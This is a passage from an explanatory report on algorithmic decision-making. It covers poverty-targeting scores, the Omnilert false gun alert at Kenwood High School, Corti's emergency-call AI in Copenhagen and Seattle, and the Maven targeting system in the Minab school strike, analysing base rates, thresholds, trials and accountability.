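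If the agency instead paid each household $100 a month for a year from a budget of $2.4 million, the survey would take only about 5% of the budget and leave enough for 1,891 households. Using the survey would then be better than using the scores if more than 53% of the households selected with it were in need.

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with real data from Bangladesh and Togo. Phone scores were the most cost-effective method when a programme had to screen many households on a small budget. The paper estimates that phone scores would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

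In Bangladesh, the researchers also compared the phone score with selection by local residents. In each of 180 neighbourhoods, 12 to 25 people met to identify the poorest households. The researchers then measured how many of the 21% of households with the lowest consumption each method found.

| Method | Share of the poorest 21% found |
|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% |
| Phone score | 32% |
| Neighbourhood meeting | 26% |
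| Random choice | 21% |

The phone score was more accurate than the meetings, but both were much closer to a lottery than to the proxy means test. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the meetings because the researchers had asked residents to find the households with the lowest socioeconomic status, not the lowest consumption. Residents were also more likely to choose widows and widowers. Some of their apparent errors may have been reasonable judgements about need.

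The ranking of the methods might also change over time, which the Bangladesh study did not examine. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes a study in Burkina Faso in which a proxy means test was at first more accurate than community selection but was less accurate after one year.

The evidence that politics affects who receives aid is weaker. Aiken and colleagues found no sign that the meetings in Bangladesh systematically excluded ethnic minorities or socially isolated households. In Jordan, nine people told Human Rights Watch that connections influenced who received Takaful. Human Rights Watch could not verify this, but because the formula is secret, the agency running the program cannot convincingly prove them wrong. A formula may stop a local official from adding a relative to the list, but whoever sets the weights still decides which groups benefit.

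A programme can also reduce the harm from errors without a better score. According to *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025), programmes usually treat estimated incomes as if they were exact. A household whose estimate is just above the cutoff then gets nothing, even when the likely error is much larger than the distance to the cutoff. The paper studies how to set the size of each payment using both the estimate and its uncertainty.

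Choosing the data is harder. Haas warns that data often cluster in places that attract journalists or donor projects, so a model may learn to associate urgency with visibility. Test data with the same gaps will hide the problem. Togo's 2020 survey had a similar gap because the researchers drew its respondents from phone records. More data could help, but Haas points out that collecting it can also expose vulnerable people to harm, and that humanitarian organisations are generally bound to collect only what they need.

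An imperfect score is therefore easiest to justify in a situation like Togo's in 2020, with no register, little time and small payments. It is much harder to justify in Jordan, which by 2023 had run Takaful for four years and had detailed records on its applicants. A programme with that much time and data can measure whom its formula excludes and publish the results.

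## A false gun alert at Kenwood High School, October 2025

School staff have minutes at most to correct a false gun alert, because armed police may already be on their way, whereas Jordan's aid agency has months to correct a mistaken decision. On the evening of 20 October 2025, software monitoring the cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, indicated that a student might be holding a gun. School and police officials looked at the images and cancelled the alert within two minutes. Seventeen minutes later, police arrived, drew their guns and handcuffed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos after football practice.

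### From the camera to the police

The software, from the Virginia company Omnilert, searches images from a school's existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), it estimates how likely each object is to be a threat. Omnilert's staff review detections that score above a set threshold and send any they do not filter out to the school district, with video and enlarged images.

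According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's safety department next either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. If they cancel it, nobody should do anything more. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness". Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner.

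| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police department official who works with schools review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
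| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to zoom in on the student's hand. The principal told investigators that the cancellation went unnoticed until after the police had cleared the school grounds.

The cancellation was lost at 7:17, when people began relaying the alert in conversation, outside Omnilert's system. Omnilert can send a cancellation to everyone who received the original alert, but it cannot correct what those people have since told others. The precinct sent officers to a report of a person with a weapon, and the district's timeline does not show that anyone told them the report came from software. The police department was responding to an alert that its own official had helped cancel at 7:06.

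It is unclear whether the principal broke a rule. The Banner's first article, reposted by FOP Lodge 4 as *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, said the call to the resource officer followed protocol. The district later said administrators should take concerns directly to senior district staff. The principal tried to reach safety staff that evening. If the rule was hard to state even afterwards, it was probably unclear to a principal looking at what seemed to be a gun.

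### The inspector general's findings

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog, published its investigation in November 2025. It concluded that the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand had set off the alert, rather than the bag itself. His hand was near his hip or pocket and held an "unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers". Matthews adds that the item's reflective surface contributed. An Omnilert spokesperson had earlier blamed the lighting on the bag, among other problems with the image. If the hand mattered as much as the investigators concluded, training the software to recognise snack bags would not prevent similar alerts, because students hold phones and keys in much the same way.

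The investigators also found that enlarging the image on a phone could cause a user to miss the cancellation message. This is a serious flaw because staff cancel most of the system's alerts. Careful recipients are especially likely to enlarge the image to check whether the object is a gun.

District officials said that principals and other administrators had received in-person training before the system went live. The investigators could not confirm this because nobody gave them attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training.

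The inspector general found no bias in the detection because the software looks at moving objects and does not consider race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. The inspector general's reasoning is good evidence that nobody designed the software to single out Black students, but weaker evidence that it is equally accurate for everyone, because a program can ignore race and still have more trouble with some combinations of skin tone, clothing and light. Testing that would require comparing false detections of people with different skin tones holding the same objects in the same places. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

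The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and hold training twice a year. The district agreed and said it had already retrained all its administrators. These steps make it less likely that a principal will miss a cancellation. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports from the investigation that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, and the steps do little about that problem.

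### The students' lawsuit

On 17 November 2026, Allen and three friends who had been with him sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. Their claims go further than the inspector general's findings, and no court has ruled on them. *Omnilert*, a web page by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, describes the complaint. All four say that police forced them to their knees at gunpoint, handcuffed them and searched them. They also allege that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert more than ten minutes after it was cancelled, without checking whether it was still active. A screenshot would be a good explanation for how the cancellation was missed, since it would still show a suspected gun after the alert was cancelled.

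Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, quotes the complaint as accusing the schools of using the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with the cancellation at 7:06, which followed the district's protocol. The narrower claim, that the district had no adequate procedure for making sure the police learned of a cancellation, fits the known events much better.

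The lawyers propose that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. They represent one side in the case, but their proposal addresses the failure at 7:17 more directly than retraining does. A dispatcher who looked up the alert would have found the cancellation even if the principal and the resource officer had both missed it.

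According to Matthews, the students also allege that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present, and that more than 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false. Both numbers are easy to misread because school cameras rarely capture guns.

### Fewer than one in 2,500

The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged, which left 4%. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, the share of initial detections that required police was less than

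0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004,

or one in 2,500. The Banner reports that staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. Even 2,000 forwarded alerts would imply about 50,000 initial detections.

Not all of the other 2,499 in every 2,500 detections were mistakes. Some of the alerts involved replica weapons, which the software is supposed to flag. An alert about a police officer's pistol would also be correct, but staff would have no reason to call the police about it. The count also depends on staff decisions, which can be wrong in either direction. Staff could cancel an alert about a real gun and never find out. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, an Omnilert alert brought police to nearby Parkville High School, where they moved students and searched the building but found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

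A false alarm rate is usually the share of harmless scenes that set off an alert, whereas the inspector general's figures are shares of the alerts. A detector can therefore have an extremely low false alarm rate even when nearly all its alerts are false.

An invented example shows how. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras in the district's schools (the district says more than 7,000). Suppose software checks one image a minute from each of 9,500 cameras, for ten hours a day on 180 school days. That makes

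9,500 × 600 × 180 = 1,026,000,000

images a year. Suppose a real gun is visible in ten of them, and the software detects nine. If it wrongly flags only one harmless image in 100,000, it still produces about 10,260 false detections a year, or 57 every school day. Its precision is 9 in 10,269, less than 0.1%. Reviewers who removed 96% of the false detections and none of the real ones would still forward about 410 false alerts with the nine real ones, for a precision of about 2%.

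The low base rate, about one image in 100 million, causes this result. In a sales demonstration where half the video clips showed an actor with a gun, more than 99.99% of the same software's alerts would be correct.

The alleged 90% score could mislead for the same reason. Suppose a developer calibrates a detector on a set of images, half of which show guns. In that set, an object that scores 90% is nine times as likely to be a gun as not. But if only one in 10,000 similar-looking objects in a schoolyard is a gun, the odds that an object with the same score is a gun are about 9 to 10,000, a probability of less than 0.1%. This is an extreme case of the prior probability shift described earlier. The example does not describe how Omnilert calculates its scores. But a principal or police officer who sees "90%" will probably think that nine in ten such alerts are real, and very little in the district's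 record supports that.

### Choosing a threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the software miss more guns. The table continues the invented example, in which reviewers forward 4% of false detections and every real one.

| Threshold | Harmless images wrongly flagged | False detections a year | False alerts after review | Guns detected, out of 10 | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
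| Low | 1 in 100,000 | 10,260 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| Medium | 1 in 1 million | 1,026 | 41 | 7 | 15% |
| High | 1 in 10 million | 103 | 4 | 4 | 49% |

At the high threshold, about half the alerts are real, but the software misses six of the ten guns. Few school boards would accept missing that many, which is a good reason to set the threshold low and pay people to review the alerts. Baltimore County budgets $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring service.

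Gunshot detectors, which listen for gunfire instead of looking for guns, provide an example of adjustment. In San Jose, California, police could confirm only 50% of the alerts from a system from the company Flock during its first four months. The figure rose to 81% after Flock recalibrated the sensors in July 2023, according to Northeastern University's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling*. Neither percentage accounts for missed gunshots, so it is unclear whether the recalibration also made the sensors less sensitive.

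The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alert. The formula used earlier for inspecting buildings, *C*/(*C* + *L*), applies here too, with *C* as the loss from a false alarm and *L* as the loss from a missed gun. If an alert only leads a reviewer to look at a picture, and missing a gun is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary look, the threshold should be about 0.01%. Sending armed officers to confront teenagers is far more dangerous. If missing a gun is only 20 times as bad as an unnecessary armed response, the threshold for that response should be about 5%. These ratios are invented too, but any reasonable ones would give two very different thresholds.

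It makes sense for software to flag many harmless objects, as long as people check its alerts before police respond. The principal's call at 7:17 bypassed that check. Armed police responded to a detection that had justified only a human review, after the reviewers had already rejected it.

### No alert before the Antioch shooting

Omnilert's software was also running at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, on 22 January 2025, when a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria. The shooter killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded others and then died by suicide. The software raised no alert about the gun before or during the shooting.

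The school district said that the shooter had been too far from the cameras. According to Omnilert's statement, printed in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the district had installed the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. One of these was in the cafeteria but pointed at a different part of the room. The company understands that the gun was hidden until the shooting began. The software later detected police officers' drawn guns through the same camera, which is fair evidence that it was working.

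Sensitivity, the share of guns that a school detects, is the share that come into view of a camera running the software, multiplied by the share of those that the software recognises. If a gun is visible to only one camera, and a quarter of the cameras run the software, sensitivity is about 25% even with perfect recognition. On Omnilert's account, Antioch was a failure of coverage, and no detection threshold would have produced an alert.

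Running the software on more cameras would improve coverage, and Nashville has since added it to some. But if the additional cameras have views similar to the current ones, going from a quarter of the cameras to all of them would roughly quadruple the false detections. Cost is another obstacle. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) reports that districts usually equip only some of a school's cameras, at $100 to $300 per camera a year.

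Even with better coverage, an alert might have come too late at Antioch. The shooter fired ten shots in 17 seconds, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). In *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told Musa that the system usually starts an emergency response in less than 20 seconds. If the gun first became visible when the shooting began, an alert could have brought help sooner but probably could not have prevented the shots.

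Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union thinks this is the normal case, since most attackers keep a gun hidden until shortly before they use it. The Nashville district replied that some do not. The attacker who killed six people at the city's Covenant School in 2023 came from outside and walked the halls with the weapon in view, and the district believes the software would have helped there. Both arguments are plausible, but neither side offered figures on how often attackers show a gun early enough for the software to help.

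In May 2026, Antonyous Henin, a student wounded at Antioch, sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. He alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, distance, lighting and visibility limit the software. Omnilert blames the district's choice of cameras. Both could be partly right, since a district can choose cameras badly because a supplier has not explained the software's limits. The court has not ruled.

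### Working as designed

After the Kenwood incident, the Baltimore County superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do". Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed, according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. After the Antioch incident, Omnilert said that its software "did not malfunction in any way".

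This defence is partly right. No camera system can detect a hidden gun, and the Maryland Center for School Safety warns that none of the weapon detection systems it studied is completely accurate, so people must verify every alert. A system with a low threshold can also be expected to produce occasional false detections. At Kenwood, however, Omnilert's reviewers also made a mistake by forwarding the alert.

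The defence that the system worked as designed also depends on treating the software as separate from the phones, principals and police around it. Omnilert sells alerts that people will act on, so a cancellation that a user can hide by zooming in is a weakness in the product's design. If a false alert and a missed gun both count as working as designed, a school board can't learn from that phrase how often either will happen.

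Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed study of how well any commercial AI weapons detector works, let alone a trial of how people act on the alerts, like the one researchers in Copenhagen ran for emergency calls. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that their success in the real world is unknown. TechSpot's *Florida school went lockdown after AI flagged clarinet* reports that AI software mistook a clarinet for a gun and sent a school into lockdown. The district afterward called the technology an effective deterrent but gave no figures on confirmed threats.

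Districts could collect some of this evidence themselves. Staff could carry replica guns past the cameras when a school is empty and count how many the software detects, including in places where only some cameras run it. They could also record what each flagged object turned out to be, not just whether anyone called the police. The Maryland centre notes that detection depends heavily on how a system is configured, so a school with different cameras and lighting could not rely on another school's good results alone.

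## Cardiac arrest detection on emergency calls in Copenhagen and Seattle

In Copenhagen, software from the Danish company Corti correctly flagged cardiac arrests during emergency calls, but dispatchers did not recognise measurably more arrests when they were shown its alerts. Seattle later used Corti software for a different purpose on live 911 calls and has published no evidence of how it affects callers.

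### Recognising a cardiac arrest by phone

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood, and brain damage can begin within minutes, often before an ambulance arrives. A bystander can keep some blood moving by pressing on the patient's chest (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, or CPR). Many callers will do this only if a dispatcher tells them to, and the dispatcher must first recognise the arrest.

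Dispatchers miss up to 25% of cardiac arrests during the first call, according to a 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (Alfsen, Møller and colleagues, 2015) lists several reasons for missed arrests from earlier research, including the caller's emotional state and the patient's agonal breathing. Agonal breaths are gasps that can continue after the heart has stopped, and a caller may describe them as breathing.

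The Copenhagen software first converts the call to text. A second program, a classifier, then uses the words so far to estimate the probability of a cardiac arrest. It repeats the estimate every second and raises an alert once the probability passes a fixed threshold. A seven-minute call involves about 400 estimates, and one above the threshold is enough to trigger an alert. Lowering the threshold would make alerts earlier and more frequent. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that the software gave dispatchers no reasons for its alerts.

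### From recordings to live calls

In 2019, researchers at Copenhagen's emergency medical service published a test of the software on 108,607 past calls. It identified 84.1% of the cardiac arrests, about ten percentage points more than the dispatchers did, and was faster. The same group ran the software on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the results for 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned confirmed arrests. The false alarm rate is the share of calls without an arrest that triggered an alert, not the share of alerts that were wrong.

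| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| False alarm rate | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The software's precision was low mainly because only one call in 152 concerned a cardiac arrest. Distribution shift was not the problem, since the software was as accurate on live calls as on recordings.

The live test also showed that the servers were too small for the workload, which a test on recordings could not have revealed. The software processed only 75% of the 226,130 calls. The outages affected calls with and without arrests equally, so the software would have flagged about 0.85 × 0.75, or 64%, of all arrests, fewer than the dispatchers recognised without it. As with the cameras at Antioch High School, the system could miss cases because it did not cover them, as well as because it failed to recognise them.

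### The randomised trial

The researchers ran a randomised trial during the same 16 months. Whenever the software flagged a possible arrest, a random number generator determined whether the alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician.

The trial randomised 5,242 alerts. The researchers then used Denmark's cardiac arrest registry to remove false alerts, and excluded calls in which, for example, someone had started CPR before phoning. This left 654 calls.

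| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to the software's alert | 1.39 min | 1.33 min |
| Average time to the dispatcher's recognition | 1.71 min | 1.70 min |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 min | 2.48 min |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Recognition was 2.6 percentage points higher with alerts, but the 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from about −1.6 to +6.8 points. The result is compatible with a useful improvement, no effect or slight harm.

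The trial was too small to show reliably whether alerts helped dispatchers recognise more cardiac arrests. Blomberg and colleagues planned its size around an improvement of ten percentage points, the software's advantage on recorded calls. But dispatchers who saw no alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial, so alerts could have added at most 9.5 points. Even if alerts had halved the share of missed arrests, a trial of this size would have had only about a two-in-three chance of finding a significant difference.

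Dispatchers recognized a larger share of cardiac arrests in the trial than the 77.5% they recognized across all calls, probably because the trial included only arrests that the software had flagged. The words that lead the software to flag an arrest tend to make it obvious to a nurse or paramedic too.

### Why the alerts made so little difference

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and say in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more. Dispatchers missed 22 of the 318 arrests in the group with alerts. They would have missed about 30 at the rate seen in the group without alerts. The best estimate is therefore that alerts prevented about a quarter of the misses, although chance could explain the whole difference.

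Dispatchers may ignore an alert without distrusting software in general. In the group that saw alerts, 82% were false, and the proportion was much higher when an alert contradicted the dispatcher's own judgement. Across both groups, following every alert would have meant recognising 54 more arrests and sending 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens. Alerts that would have changed the response were therefore correct in only about 54 of 1,573 cases, or 3.4%. A dispatcher who had questioned the caller and heard nothing to suggest an arrest had good reason to think the alert was wrong.

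Sending an ambulance on a 3.4% chance of cardiac arrest might still have been worthwhile. Under the formula *C*/(*C* + *L*), it makes sense if missing an arrest is more than about 28 times as bad as sending an unnecessary ambulance, which seems likely in a city with spare ambulances. The extra dispatches would have added 2.7% to Copenhagen's total.

The alerts' low precision is a more convincing explanation than their number. The centre's dispatchers saw only about five a day in total, far too few to overwhelm anyone.

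The alerts came an average of about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest. But the times varied widely, and a few long calls could account for much of that average. The lead may have been shorter in a typical call, and the dispatcher still had to read the alert and perhaps ask another question about the patient's breathing.

Faster recognition helps only if someone then starts CPR. Dispatchers took roughly another 50 seconds after recognition to begin CPR instructions, longer than the time between the alert and recognition. They gave no instructions in about three in ten of the arrests they recognised, in some cases because the caller could not reach the patient.

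The evidence best supports two explanations: dispatchers already recognised most of the flagged arrests, and the alerts were usually wrong when dispatchers disagreed with them. Distrust may also have contributed, but the paper includes no interviews with dispatchers about why they ignored alerts, so it cannot distinguish distrust from a reasonable judgement about a particular call.

### When the software raises no alert

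The software missed 15% of the arrests it processed, or about 167. If automation bias had led dispatchers to take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient's heart was beating, they might have missed arrests they would otherwise have recognised.

The trial could not detect how the absence of an alert affects dispatchers because it randomised only calls that triggered one. To measure that effect, researchers would have to switch the software off for randomly chosen shifts, tell dispatchers when it is off, and compare how often they recognise cardiac arrest with and without it, counting all arrests, including those the software misses.

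The absence of an alert was probably not very reassuring to dispatchers in Copenhagen, because it could also mean that the servers were down or that an alert was being withheld for the trial. Dispatchers who used a reliable system every day would have less reason to doubt the absence of an alert.

The trial's comparison has a related weakness because the same dispatchers handled calls in both groups. Blomberg and colleagues note that dispatchers may have learned from earlier alerts to recognise arrests better without them, which would hide some of the software's benefit. If dispatchers instead took the absence of an alert as a sign that there was no arrest, they would have recognised fewer arrests in the group with hidden alerts, and the software would look more useful than it was.

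In the earlier experiment with 2,784 participants, people relied too much on AI suggestions, particularly when correcting them took effort. Copenhagen's dispatchers seem to have relied on the alerts too little. One possible reason is that ignoring an alert took no effort, while acting on it meant sending two vehicles. If so, whether dispatchers trust a system too much or too little may depend partly on which response is easier, though neither study tested this directly.

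### Silent trials and randomised trials

A silent trial runs a system on live cases and records its outputs without showing them to the people making decisions. It can measure sensitivity, precision and speed under real conditions and expose practical faults such as overloaded servers. It puts patients at little risk because nobody acts on the outputs. The hidden alerts in Copenhagen's randomised trial served as a silent trial.

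A silent trial cannot show how people will respond to the outputs, or how their response will change the system's later inputs. The Copenhagen software analyses the dispatcher's words as well as the caller's, so its accuracy depends partly on dispatchers asking good questions. If they came to rely on the alerts and asked fewer questions, the software would have less information to analyse. Google's earthquake alerts caused a similar problem by making phones vibrate, which disturbed the measurements.

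A randomised trial compares decisions made with and without the system, so it measures the people and the software together. It is slower than a test of the software alone and needs many more cases. The Copenhagen trial gathered only 654 usable cardiac arrests from 16 months of calls, and measuring an effect on survival would probably take many times that number. The results are also specific to one place, so a finding from Copenhagen's medically trained dispatchers may not apply to a centre whose dispatchers have less training.

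The silent trial should come first, since a system that performs badly when nobody acts on its output is not worth testing for its effect on decisions. But good results in a silent trial are not enough to show that the system helps patients. Blomberg and colleagues cite an earlier trial of software that interprets a baby's heart rate during labour, which also found no evidence that computer support reduced poor outcomes.

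### Seattle's nurse line prompts

Seattle's fire department began working with Corti before the pandemic, when the company tested its cardiac arrest detection on the city's calls. In 2021 the department announced that dispatchers were using Corti's software to follow and manage their call protocols, according to Business Wire's *Seattle Fire Department Launches Corti Triage*. The department says it used Corti's AI only to review completed calls until December 2023, when it began using AI prompts during live calls.

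The software analyses every medical 911 call and prompts the dispatcher when one seems suitable for a nurse line, as *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) revealed in The Seattle Times in June. These prompts do not flag cardiac arrests. The nurses work at a Texas call centre run by the city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response. They can offer alternatives such as telemedicine, but callers who still need an ambulance may wait hours for one.

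A false alarm could therefore send an unnecessary ambulance in Copenhagen but delay a needed one in Seattle. Suppose such a delay is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary ambulance trip. A Copenhagen alert would then be worth acting on if it had a 1% chance of being right, but a Seattle prompt would need to be right about 99% of the time. Good results in detecting cardiac arrest are not evidence that the software meets that 99% standard.

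A death in 2022, before the AI prompts began, shows the danger of wrongly sending a caller to the nurse line. Pamela Hogan, a retiree, called 911, was transferred to the nurse line, and was still waiting for an ambulance more than ten hours later. She never received care and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate has sued. The same relaxed rules on ambulance waits still apply to the nurse line.

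After the prompts began, dispatchers sent 32% more calls to the nurse line. Corti had announced a 50% increase, but the department corrected the figure when Beekman asked about it. The increase suggests that Seattle's dispatchers, unlike Copenhagen's, changed their decisions in response to the software. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because other things may have changed at the same time. The increase also does not show whether the additional callers were suitable for the nurse line or whether dispatchers were accepting prompts they should have rejected.

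Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently, but they did not. According to a report on a 2025 symposium, Sayre still said that "we have now validated that this AI system can work" and proposed using it on more serious calls. The published figures do not support that expansion. The department told Beekman that it had no metrics to share on whether AI had improved outcomes for callers.

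The department's main defence is that people make the decisions. Chris Lombard, an assistant chief, said that dispatchers have "the ultimate authority" and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. The lack of a penalty is a real safeguard, since a penalty would push dispatchers to agree with the software. But even with full authority, they can still defer to a prompt, particularly when the service is short of ambulances. According to KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026), fire chief Harold Scoggins told the city council in September that the department had introduced the tool to help with a rapidly rising call load, and acknowledged that it does not track diverted calls.

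Officials are considering tracking ambulance waiting times, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026). That would help, but the department would also need to know how many of the diverted callers were seriously ill. It could hide a random half of the prompts, as Copenhagen did with its alerts, and have clinicians review the calls without knowing which ones had hidden prompts. The comparison would show whether the prompts cause dispatchers to divert people who need an ambulance.

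### Accents, disabilities and race

In 2019, a technology officer in Seattle's government warned the fire department in a memo that using AI on medical calls could create equity risks. The memo listed accents, disabilities and race as possible sources of bias, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). The officer recommended ways to reduce the risks, including a plan to share details with the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a reprint of Beekman's November story, reports that those recommendations apparently led to almost no action. Experts have called on the department to suspend the software until it completes a public evaluation.

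The memo predates the live prompts by four years, so it is a warning about this kind of system, not evidence that the prompts are biased. The risk is still plausible, because speech recognition that handles an accent or a speech impairment badly may drop or change important words. In Copenhagen, losing the words "not breathing" could prevent a correct alert. In Seattle, losing "chest pain" could make a serious call look suitable for the nurse line and trigger a wrong prompt.

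Overall accuracy can hide such a problem. Suppose one in ten arrests comes from callers whose speech the software handles poorly, and it detects 58% of those arrests and 88% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity would be

0.1 × 58% + 0.9 × 88% = 85%,

the same as in Copenhagen. Blomberg and colleagues report the callers' sex and relationship to the patient, but not their accent or first language. Their trial also could not reveal whether the software misses more arrests among some callers, because those arrests never triggered an alert and so never entered it.

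Researchers could detect the difference in a silent trial if they recorded the relevant characteristics and checked every call against what happened to the patient. Among 1,110 arrests, a group of 111 would be large enough to distinguish 58% from 88% with confidence, but a group of 11 would be too small. A city may therefore need to combine its data with other cities' or use test calls to check the software for callers who speak less common languages.

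Seattle has assessed another Corti product more openly. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a pilot in which software transcribes paramedics' conversations with patients. Paramedics tell patients about the software, turn it off if a patient objects, and check the transcript before using it. Beekman found in June that the department did not tell 911 callers that AI was analysing their calls, and that the city had not reviewed the live prompts under its surveillance ordinance. Lombard promised the department would be open about its use of AI from then on.

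## The Maven targeting system and the school strike in Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled program, to help choose targets that day. It reportedly still listed the school building as part of a naval base. Unlike a dispatcher, who can question a caller about a doubtful alert, an officer approving an airstrike usually has nobody to ask and must rely on records that other people compiled, sometimes years earlier.

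### What Maven does

Maven is software from the American company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used it to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons to attack them. Maven combines data from more than 150 sources, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation summarised in Russian in *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how users can plan a strike by clicking and dragging within a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Commanders then decide whether to strike.

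The targeting software grew out of Project Maven, which Google designed in the 2010s to help analysts search video. Google withdrew in 2018 after employees objected, and Palantir took over. Defense One (2026) describes Claude, Anthropic's language model, as one part of the system. By March 2026 every regional US command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

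Accounts differ on how much the system does by itself. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven, with Claude embedded, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not independently select targets. Some of this disagreement may be about wording, because a program that ranks an existing list can be said to recommend the top entries even though it did not find them.

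Maven can also recognise objects in images. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, it was roughly 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. But none of the main accounts of the Minab strike blames image recognition. The military's records gave the building's correct location but listed the wrong use for it.

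### From naval base to school

The building once stood inside a compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). It was less than 100 yards from the remaining naval installation, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The table shows how the building stayed on the target list and what kind of evidence supports each step.

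| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A wall and separate entrances appear between the school and the base | Satellite images |
| 2018 | Brightly coloured walls and a football pitch are visible | Satellite images |
| 2019 | An intelligence analyst notes the change in a system with no connection to the main target database | Unnamed sources |
| After 2019 | Reviewers examine the site repeatedly, but nobody corrects the database | Unnamed sources |
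| Before the strike | Commanders bypass warnings that intelligence on possible targets is out of date | Unnamed sources |
| 28 February 2026 | Missiles hit the school | Videos and satellite images |

Katrina Manson of Bloomberg described the 2019 note in a June article, translated into Russian as ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026). The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies on manual entries. At least two other systems in which analysts record what they see in images have never been connected to it. The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with a more automated database called MARS, but the project is years behind schedule. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both databases, labelled the school a military target when it passed the site to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school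 in Iran*.

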